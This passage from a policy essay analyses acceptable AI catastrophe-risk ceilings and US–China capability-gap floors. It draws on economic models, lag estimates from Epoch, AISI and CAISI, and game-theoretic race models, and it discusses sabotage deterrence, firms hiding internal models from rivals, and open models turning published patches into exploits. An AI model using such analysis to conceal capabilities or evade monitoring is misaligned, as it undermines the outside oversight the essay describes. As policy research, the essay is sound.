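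The cutoffs also assume that people must adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. To illustrate this with invented numbers in his second model, suppose adopting AI now carries a 4 per cent risk, and five years of safety work would halve it. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the 4 per cent risk is below the cutoff, and adopting now raises total discounted wellbeing by 0.9 per cent compared with never adopting. Waiting five years before adopting raises it by 2.3 per cent. The break-even risk is therefore too high a ceiling whenever a safer option exists.

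In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks instead how much it is worth paying to lower the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. His main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, which spending could halve. The best level of spending would then be 15.8 per cent of national output a year, even if future generations were given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

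Jones's formula implies that a risk of about 0.67 per cent would remain after all that spending. The risk already meets a ceiling of 1 per cent, so that ceiling would require none of the spending. No amount of money would bring the risk down to 0.5 per cent. The nuclear approach handles this better than a single ceiling because operators have to keep reducing the risk below the upper limit as long as the cost is reasonable.

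### Longer lives and the risk of not building AI

People who want to build AI quickly can argue that going without it is also dangerous, because advanced AI might cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes, and people will die if those benefits never arrive. Jones gives the clearest version of this argument in his figures for longer lives. With γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent if AI also doubles life expectancy.

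The increase is so large because longer lives add years, while wealth only makes existing years more comfortable. Jones discounts future wellbeing partly because people may die before they can enjoy it. If AI halves the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, his total discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth a third more. A one in four chance of losing everything would exactly cancel that gain.

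Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones weights the future much more heavily, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If lives double in length, it rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because every future generation would benefit from longer lives. Few people would accept a 90 per cent chance of extinction on these grounds. Jones notes that in his model a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which many people would reject.

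Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, reject this kind of trade for intolerable risks, which they think no benefit could justify, but they want regulators to weigh risks and benefits at lower levels. This rules out a calculation that makes a 90 per cent risk acceptable, but somebody still has to decide at what level a risk becomes intolerable.

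The comparison with not building AI is weakest as an argument for speed. In an invented example, other dangers carry a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe over a century, and AI would reduce this to 1 per cent. If the choice is between AI now and no AI for a century, AI could itself add a risk of about 2 per cent and the two options would be equally risky. But if the choice is between AI now and AI next year, waiting gives up only one year of the extra protection, or about 0.02 percentage points. Rushing is worthwhile only if it adds less risk than that. The same reasoning applies to medicines, although waiting would do much more harm if AI were about to halve the death rate.

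### What people say they would accept

Surveys could ask people directly how much risk they would tolerate, instead of inferring it from an economic model. However, the best-known figures are estimates of how large the risk is, rather than how much risk people would accept. Jones cites a 2024 study by Grace and co-workers, who surveyed more than 2,500 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. The researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the exact question, and the mean was above 10 per cent.

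One researcher who estimates a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe might consider it worth taking, while another might consider it outrageous but see no way to stop it, so the estimate is weak evidence of what either would accept. It is still far above the limits in other industries. At the UK's upper nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year, the risk would take more than 500 years to add up to 5 per cent.

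Raman and colleagues cite a different survey, in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breached a threshold. Neither finding establishes what level of risk should count as intolerable.

To measure tolerance, a survey would have to ask for the highest risk people would accept, and state the harm, the period, the expected benefits and the alternative. The answer would probably depend heavily on that wording. Someone might reject a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth but accept the same risk for a cancer cure. Raman and colleagues expect people's appetite for risk to depend on whether the question is about lives lost or quality of life. Respondents may also struggle to distinguish one in 10,000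 from one in a million, although the second risk is a hundred times smaller.

Setting the ceiling at the average survey answer would also impose a risk on people who have refused it. If half the public would accept 5 per cent and half would accept almost nothing, the ceiling would be about 2.5 per cent, which is more than the second group would accept. Surveys can show what people think and how divided they are, but a risk that a majority tolerates is not one that everybody has consented to.

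### Applying a ceiling to a probability nobody can measure

Even if people agreed on a ceiling of 1 per cent a year, they could not use the record of past catastrophes to check whether developers were meeting it. If the risk stayed constant, observers would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a higher risk with 95 per cent confidence. Airlines can test their limits against vast numbers of flights, but nobody can run an AI race many times to see how often it ends in catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues note that this lack of data is a particular problem for estimates of the risk of losing control of AI.

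Analysts can break the risk into steps and estimate each one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 10 per cent chance that its safeguards then fail, a 20 per cent chance that somebody exploits the failure and a 10 per cent chance that nobody contains the result. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.1 per cent, well below the ceiling. If each figure is really twice as high, the risk is 1.6 per cent, which exceeds the ceiling. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of two about every step, so a precise-looking total may give false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this problem with numerical risk scores in general.

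Raman and colleagues accept that good estimates may be unavailable and call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They recommend a safety margin, so that developers act when a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". For weapons-related abilities, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to human expert level, especially for models that anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and the developer can't take them back. They would not treat every detectable improvement as intolerable, because that would discourage companies from looking for small improvements.

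These thresholds are easier to apply than a probability, but their wording leaves much to judgement. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as greater than detectable, which could cover a wide range of risks. Their examples of more exact thresholds use placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers. A developer who follows their advice will be cautious, but cannot say how much risk remains or whether a different threshold would be better.

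Robust satisficing lets an analyst apply a ceiling without settling on a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but each scenario still needs its own probability. The analyst could instead make the scenarios so detailed that each one either ends in catastrophe or doesn't. The ceiling would then apply to the share of scenarios that end in catastrophe, which brings back the problem of how to weight them.

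Whoever sets the ceiling also needs a rule for cases where the range of estimated risk extends both above and below it. Raman and colleagues describe two possible tests for the increase in ability that a model provides. One requires the average estimate to be below the threshold, and the other requires the upper end of the range to be below it. The same choice arises with a risk ceiling. Suppose analysts put the annual risk at 0.6 per cent, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 3 per cent. With a ceiling of either 1 or 2 per cent, the model would pass the first test and fail the second. The decision would therefore depend on how much proof of safety the developer has to provide, not on which of the two ceilings is chosen.

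## How could a tolerable capability gap be chosen?

Analysts can test rival AI systems against each other, so they have better evidence about a capability gap than about the probability of catastrophe. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and Qian infers from US policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

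### Four aims behind a gap floor

A country might want the largest possible lead, a lead long enough for a stated purpose, parity, or a lag it can survive. Each aim calls for a different minimum acceptable gap.

In 2022, the goal of US policy on computer chips changed from a sufficient lead to the largest possible one. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He named AI among the technologies that mattered most, and AI developers depend on these chips, but he did not set a target for AI models.

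A two-generation lead can serve as a floor, because a policy either achieves it or doesn't. Seeking the largest possible lead sets no floor, because a longer lead would always be better. In the earlier invented example with three policies and six scenarios, an official who sought only the longest lead would always choose racing. The official could instead set a risk ceiling and choose the policy with the longest lead among those that stay within it in all six scenarios. The official would then choose racing with a ceiling of 15 per cent, safer racing with 11 per cent and joint pacing with 9 per cent. This method would not require the official to say how long a lead the country needs, but the choice of policy would depend entirely on the risk ceiling.

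More recent US statements also don't specify how large a lead would be enough. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that the White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race" and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The US standards agency NIST describes its AI testing centre as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Even a one-month lead would count as leadership, while Sacks's remark that every month counts implies that no lead is long enough. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan himself wrote that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China.

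In an essay that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closer to defining a sufficient lead. He too wants democracies to be as far ahead as possible, but he explains that their lead limits how much they can slow down before projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party overtake them. Anyone who knows how long the slowdown needs to last can therefore put a number on the lead required. Without a number, Qian warns, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

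A country that sets parity as its minimum accepts no gap. China's 2017 national AI plan set goals of reaching the world's most advanced level by 2020 and becoming the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030, so parity was a step towards leadership. Kyle Chan emphasised a different part of Chinese policy when he told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers do not aim to build AGI but want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government. His testimony is an outsider's account, and officials may want more than they state in public.

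A country with that goal might tolerate a lag of several months if its own systems were good enough for factories and hospitals. Chinese companies have concentrated on models built with "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW, but they did so while US export controls kept them short of advanced chips. Their lag is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept given a choice. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and they may tolerate much less lag than a factory can.

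### What the estimates compare

Two widely quoted estimates measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which stay under their developers' control. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The low end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 short tasks, and the high end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker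 evidence because it has fewer of them.

Neither figure measures the whole gap between the United States and China. Epoch compared open models with closed ones regardless of country. OpenAI has released an open model and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, so this comparison does not cleanly separate American models from Chinese ones. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

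Direct comparisons of the two countries tend to give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and placed it about eight months behind in May 2026. The model looks only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be because testers ran the open models through outside providers, which can make them perform worse.

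Newer estimates are in the same range. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (ChinaTalk, December 2026) starts with Epoch's average of seven months and adds about two for models that US companies use internally before releasing them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reports a forecast that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese developers struggle with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

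### How the unit changes the gap

The gap between US and Chinese AI looks small when expressed as a percentage. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found gaps of 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the measure.

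A small difference in scores can hide a long lag when both models are near the top of a test's scale. In CAISI's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 100 to 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and by 78 to 44 per cent on a private programming test. CAISI's combined scores across all the tests imply that GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving a given task. An official who would accept nothing worse than parity with China could conclude that China had nearly caught up or was still far behind, depending on which test the official chose.

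The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of different difficulty on a scale with no upper limit. Converting its points into months requires an assumption about the pace of progress. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that. A lead of 5 points equals four months at the faster pace and about seven and a half months at the slower one. A country that keeps its minimum lead at four months while progress accelerates therefore demands a larger advantage in capability, perhaps without realising it.

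Measured gaps do not convert from months to points this neatly. Epoch's four-month lag in May came with an average gap of 8 points rather than 5, and in October 2025 Epoch AI reported a three-month lag and a gap of about 7 points. One likely reason is that scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4, which left the Chinese model nearly 8 points behind.

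These lags all measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also estimates when the follower will reach the leader's present ability. In July 2026 the newer Kimi K3 was about five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index, and only about one and a half months behind on a rival index that gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks. But if both countries' trends continued, a Chinese model would need about eleven months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a plausible range of nine to fourteen. A government that wants to know how long an advantage will last needs this forward-looking estimate, though it is much less certain.

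A government could also set the floor in terms of computing power, which it can influence more directly. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, the institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that China recovers about half of it through distillation. If the relationship holds, each halving of the US advantage would shorten the 13-month lead by about three and a quarter months, so US developers could give up half their computing power and still expect a lead of nearly ten months before accounting for distillation. However, a floor in computing power would not account for a rival finding a training method that needs less of it.

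Qian considers other inputs even less informative. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it cannot turn that power into useful computing. Its advantage in data is also doubtful, because developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western internet data.

For deployed systems, the ranking may depend on price and reach as much as on ability. A report by JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China on adoption, scale and AI built into physical systems. If China's bet is right, a floor set in months of model capability measures the wrong thing. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but people can run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

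Military use is even harder to measure. Armed forces gain nothing from a better model until they have built it into weapons, planning or intelligence work, and they keep the results secret. Tests on AISI's simulated networks resemble military use more than a mathematics test does, but the networks have no active defenders.

### How long would a lead need to be?

A lead deters a rival only if the rival expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. None of these estimates shows how many months of lead that requires. That depends partly on how quickly each side can put a new model to military use. In a hypothetical example, the leader's models are seven months ahead. If both sides take 18 months to turn a model into a working defence system, the leader fields its system seven months before the rival. If the rival takes only 12 months, the leader's advantage shrinks to one month. A country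 that can retaliate effectively with weaker systems may not need a lead, so its gap floor could be a lag.

A minimum gap is easier to work out when its purpose is to defend against new hacking abilities. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. If defenders needed two months to find weaknesses with a new model, one month to write fixes and five months for most users to install them, they would need a lead of eight months, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months would be too short. Since attackers can download an open model from any country, the minimum should apply to the gap between closed and open models, not the gap between the United States and China.

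The actual preparation time may be longer after an unusually large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. AISI cautions that its estimate for earlier models does not predict whether open models will match this jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint AISI and CAISI evaluation but remained far behind the leading US models. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index and trailed closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

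Defenders can also reduce the lead they need. If users installed fixes in two months instead of five, the requirement in the invented example would fall from eight months to five. Faster installation would also leave less time for attacks built from published fixes. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A longer lead in models doesn't protect people who are still waiting for a fix that is already public.

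For a pause to do safety work, the calculation depends on how fast each side moves. In another invented example, the leader is 8 index points ahead and both sides normally gain 15 points a year. The time the leader has, in months, is:

12 × (points it can afford to lose) ÷ (rival's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain during the pause)

The table compares a gap floor of 4 points with parity.

| What happens | Months until the lead falls to 4 points | Months until parity |
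|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, rival continues as before | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Leader continues at half speed, rival continues as before | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Leader stops, rival slows to half speed | 6.4 | 12.8 |

The rival might slow down without any agreement if it depends on copying. ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. It includes distillation, buying training data more cheaply a few months later, and adopting techniques that US developers have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without these benefits. It concludes that if the United States limited its developers' computing power, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

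The effect would take time, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already public. It would also be smaller if US companies had already blocked most copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Delaying public releases by six months would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models, so ChinaTalk expects it to reduce the true US lead only slightly, if at all. The delay would give US developers time to test each model before release, but they would keep building more capable systems in the meantime, so safety researchers would have no more time before the next model exists.

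In all these cases, whether the lead is long enough depends on how much time the safety work needs. If researchers needed two years with no further advances, even the widest gap Epoch recorded, 14 months, would be too short unless the rival also slowed down.

### Would a few months matter?

One argument that small gaps matter little is that capabilities spread quickly. 80,000 Hours argues that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. If a country wants to keep others from getting a dangerous capability for a decade, a seven-month lead is barely better than a four-month one.

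The opposite argument is that AI could speed up AI research. As ChinaTalk notes, most of that research is software work, so a model that can program on its own can help build its successor. Suppose a developer's research doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level, so that it gains 30 index points a year instead of 15. The leader reaches that level six months before its rival, when it is 7.5 points ahead. When the rival reaches it, the leader is 15 points ahead. Both then gain 30 points a year, so the gap stays at 15 points and the rival is still six months behind.

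In this invented case, a gap floor in months would show no change even though the difference in capability had doubled. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the lead. Defenders preparing for a particular hacking ability would still have six months. A government that fears a decisive military advantage might worry much more about a rival 15 points ahead than one 7.5 points ahead.

For the same reason, a steady lag in months is no evidence against accelerating research. The gap in index points is more informative, but so far it shows no clear pattern. According to scaling01, Anthropic's score was rising by 25 points a year in July, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai (which makes GLM) and 13.8 for Moonshot (which makes Kimi). That could be an early sign of research speeding up, but Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 if Mythos Preview is excluded. The average gap between open and closed models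 grew only from about 7 points to 8 between Epoch's two estimates. A government that expects AI to speed up research would do better to set its gap floor in points, or in specific abilities such as finding software flaws, and to check it against several releases.

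## What happens when rivals hold incompatible floors?

Two rivals cannot both be ahead, so if each insists on a lead, at least one will be dissatisfied. If the United States requires a four-month lead over China and China requires at least parity, no gap is acceptable to both, however well they negotiate.

### When two gap floors are compatible

Let x be a country's lead over its rival in months, with a negative x meaning that the country is behind. Suppose the country needs a lead of at least a months and its rival needs a lead of at least b. The rival's requirement means that x can be no higher than −b. A gap that suits both therefore exists only if a is no higher than −b, or:

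a + b ≤ 0

If both countries insist on a one-month lead, a + b is 2 and no gap satisfies both. If the country tolerates a lag of 3 months and its rival tolerates 6, a is −3 and b is −6, and both accept any gap from the country being 3 months behind to its being 6 months ahead. If both insist on parity, they agree only when x is exactly zero. That could not last long, because capabilities jump whenever a company releases a new model.

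Measurement errors narrow the range that both sides can accept. If each side can misjudge the gap by up to two months in either direction, the nine-month range in this invented example shrinks to five, from 1 month behind to 4 ahead. In the rest of the original range, one side may believe its floor has been breached when it hasn't. Real estimates differ by more than this. A Chinese government willing to tolerate a six-month lag would accept the two months suggested by the tests DeepSeek chose for its V4 Pro model, but worry about CAISI's estimate of eight.

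Two countries can both lead if they care about different things. If the United States wants the most capable models and China wants the widest use of AI in its economy, both could meet their floors at once. This would stop working if frontier models brought a large military advantage, because China would then have to care about them too.

Risk ceilings conflict in another way. A global catastrophe would harm both countries, so any level of risk that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the other. But the country with the looser ceiling has no reason to go below it. If one country accepts an annual risk of 1 per cent and its rival's programme alone creates a risk of 3 per cent, the stricter country can meet its ceiling only by changing what its rival does.

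Compatible floors don't guarantee restraint either. A country that can live with parity may still prefer a lead and race to get one. Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when self-interested rivals would hold back.

### Two firms that could both slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its accumulated progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Nobody chooses this threshold, so it is not a floor in the satisficing sense.

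There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it crosses the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard never falls as capability moves further above the threshold, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

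Suppose the firms are tied exactly on the safety threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) and they face no danger. With a discount rate of r and a starting profit of 1, this is worth:

Joint pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

If they race, profits grow faster, at a rate of α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ, as the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. So:

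Joint racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. After r cancels out, this condition becomes:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the effective hazard must be at least 0.02 per unit of time.

The next table uses invented numbers for the remaining quantities. Time is in years, α is 0.10, β is 0.06, r is 0.10, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Values are in years of the firm's current profit.

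| Hazard (per cent a year) | Both pace | Both race | Race while the other firm keeps pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

These firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster might do to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that did weigh that harm would be easier to persuade to pace. The cutoff of 2 per cent a year works like an unannounced risk ceiling. It is 200 times the UK's upper nuclear limit and adds up to an 18 per cent chance of disaster over ten years of racing. Rational firms could therefore race at a risk that the public would never accept.

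### When racing and pacing are both possible

An equilibrium is a set of plans in which neither firm can do better by changing its own plan alone. Fudenberg and Koh first consider plans that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. They find three regions:

- **Effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms on the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing.
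- **Effective hazard between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Effective hazard above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With the invented numbers, the cutoffs are 2 and 5 per cent a year. The second is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up all the growth from its own capability, while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but either would lose by slowing down if its rival was certain to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a small loss is enough to keep the race going, since a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows.

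Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2.5 per cent. Patience also helps when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to later danger.

Whether tied firms would pause also depends on how far their capability is already above the threshold. In the invented case, with a hazard of 3 per cent, they would stop and wait for safety to catch up if they were no more than about 1.3 years of full-speed progress above it, which would mean a pause of up to about 2.6 years. If they were further ahead, they would keep racing, because a longer pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the hazard throughout. Firms that delay a slowdown may therefore reach a point where slowing down is no longer in their interest.

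Pacing in this equilibrium also tends to end in a tie. The lagging firm races to catch up, and the leader, if it slows down at all, waits for it. Although a firm that cares only about profit can accept a tie, a government that insists on a four-month lead can't, even at a hazard level where pacing would leave both sides better off. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but requiring a minimum lead would change the result.

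### What hidden capabilities change

Companies often use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead would equal three months of full-speed progress.

When the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the actual hazard always stays below the upper one, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the invented example, firms could tolerate a lag of up to about 4.8 years at a hazard of 3 per cent, but only about five months at 2.1 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models, since this shortens the time a rival could cheat unnoticed.

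The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but under deep uncertainty they may disagree about it. Suppose one firm puts it at 3 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. The more worried firm would be willing to pace, but the other expects 14.3 from racing and 12.5 from pacing, so it races. The lower estimate therefore decides the outcome, whether or not it is more accurate.

### When would two states accept a moratorium?

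*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a single choice by two states that could build superintelligence. Each either races or pauses to maximise safety. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then completely safe.

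A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 0, the loser does as well as the winner, and when W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe causes each state a loss of C, which can be larger than 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead in capability affects the chance of winning. When σ is small, even a slight lead is likely to decide the race.

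For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following minimum values of C at which a state would pause.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do, much as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable, because losing is less bad. Doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less.

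The result is different when one state is well ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2 and the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice. The formulas then predict that the leader will pause whatever its rival does, and that the rival will race. The leader's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 6, but raises the rival's chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38. A leader concerned mainly about risk might accept this, but one with a strict gap floor would not.

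Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. The 15 per cent figure is also a rough choice, because they base it on surveys in which researchers estimated the danger from advanced AI in general, rather than from a state that races and wins.

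They argue that perceptions of C are rising and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but a government can found an institute without being willing to give up a lead. Anthropic (2026) was less hopeful in its February announcement of a new safety policy, describing US policy as having shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

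Both models show that rivals can end up racing even when their floors are compatible. If they race because one insists on a lead that the other won't accept, better monitoring won't stop them, and at least one has to change its floor. If both would prefer a mutual pause but each expects the other to cheat, monitoring may be enough.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep rivals in line?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state's bid for AI dominance would probably provoke its rivals to sabotage it. A state that feared permanent subordination could disrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb a data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh mention it among proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and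 China by threatening a rival's data centres.

The threat gives the lagging state a way to enforce its own gap floor. If it can tolerate a six-month lag and would attack to prevent a longer one, the leader gains nothing from trying to get eight months ahead. Seeking the largest possible lead would then be self-defeating, and both states would have a reason to find a gap they could both tolerate.

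For this to work, the lagging state has to know how large the gap is. If its estimate could be wrong by two months either way, it might attack when the real gap was only four months, or fail to react until the gap reached eight. It would also have to account for models its rival had not released. An attack on a data centre is much easier to justify if everyone knows in advance what counts as a bid for dominance, but that is hard to define when ordinary commercial research also produces more capable systems.

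The threat also has to be believable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if either one breaks the arrangement. Carrying out that threat is in a firm's own interest when the hazard is below the model's upper cutoff. Sabotage between nuclear powers could start a war, so a state would attack only if it considered falling behind even worse. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenging the assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage. If that challenge is correct, the lagging state has less reason to risk an attack, and its rival has less reason to fear one.

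A leader could also respond by hiding or dispersing its data centres instead of slowing down. This would make its progress harder to observe and voluntary pacing harder to sustain. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful against large, visible training runs, and much less so against a research team that finds a cheaper method.

### How Anthropic made its risk commitment conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a promise the company first made in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring a temporary pause in training if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise always depended partly on competitors,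 because it made an exception for cases where a less careful rival had gone ahead first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and made competitors central to the commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, mostly involving "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

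| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
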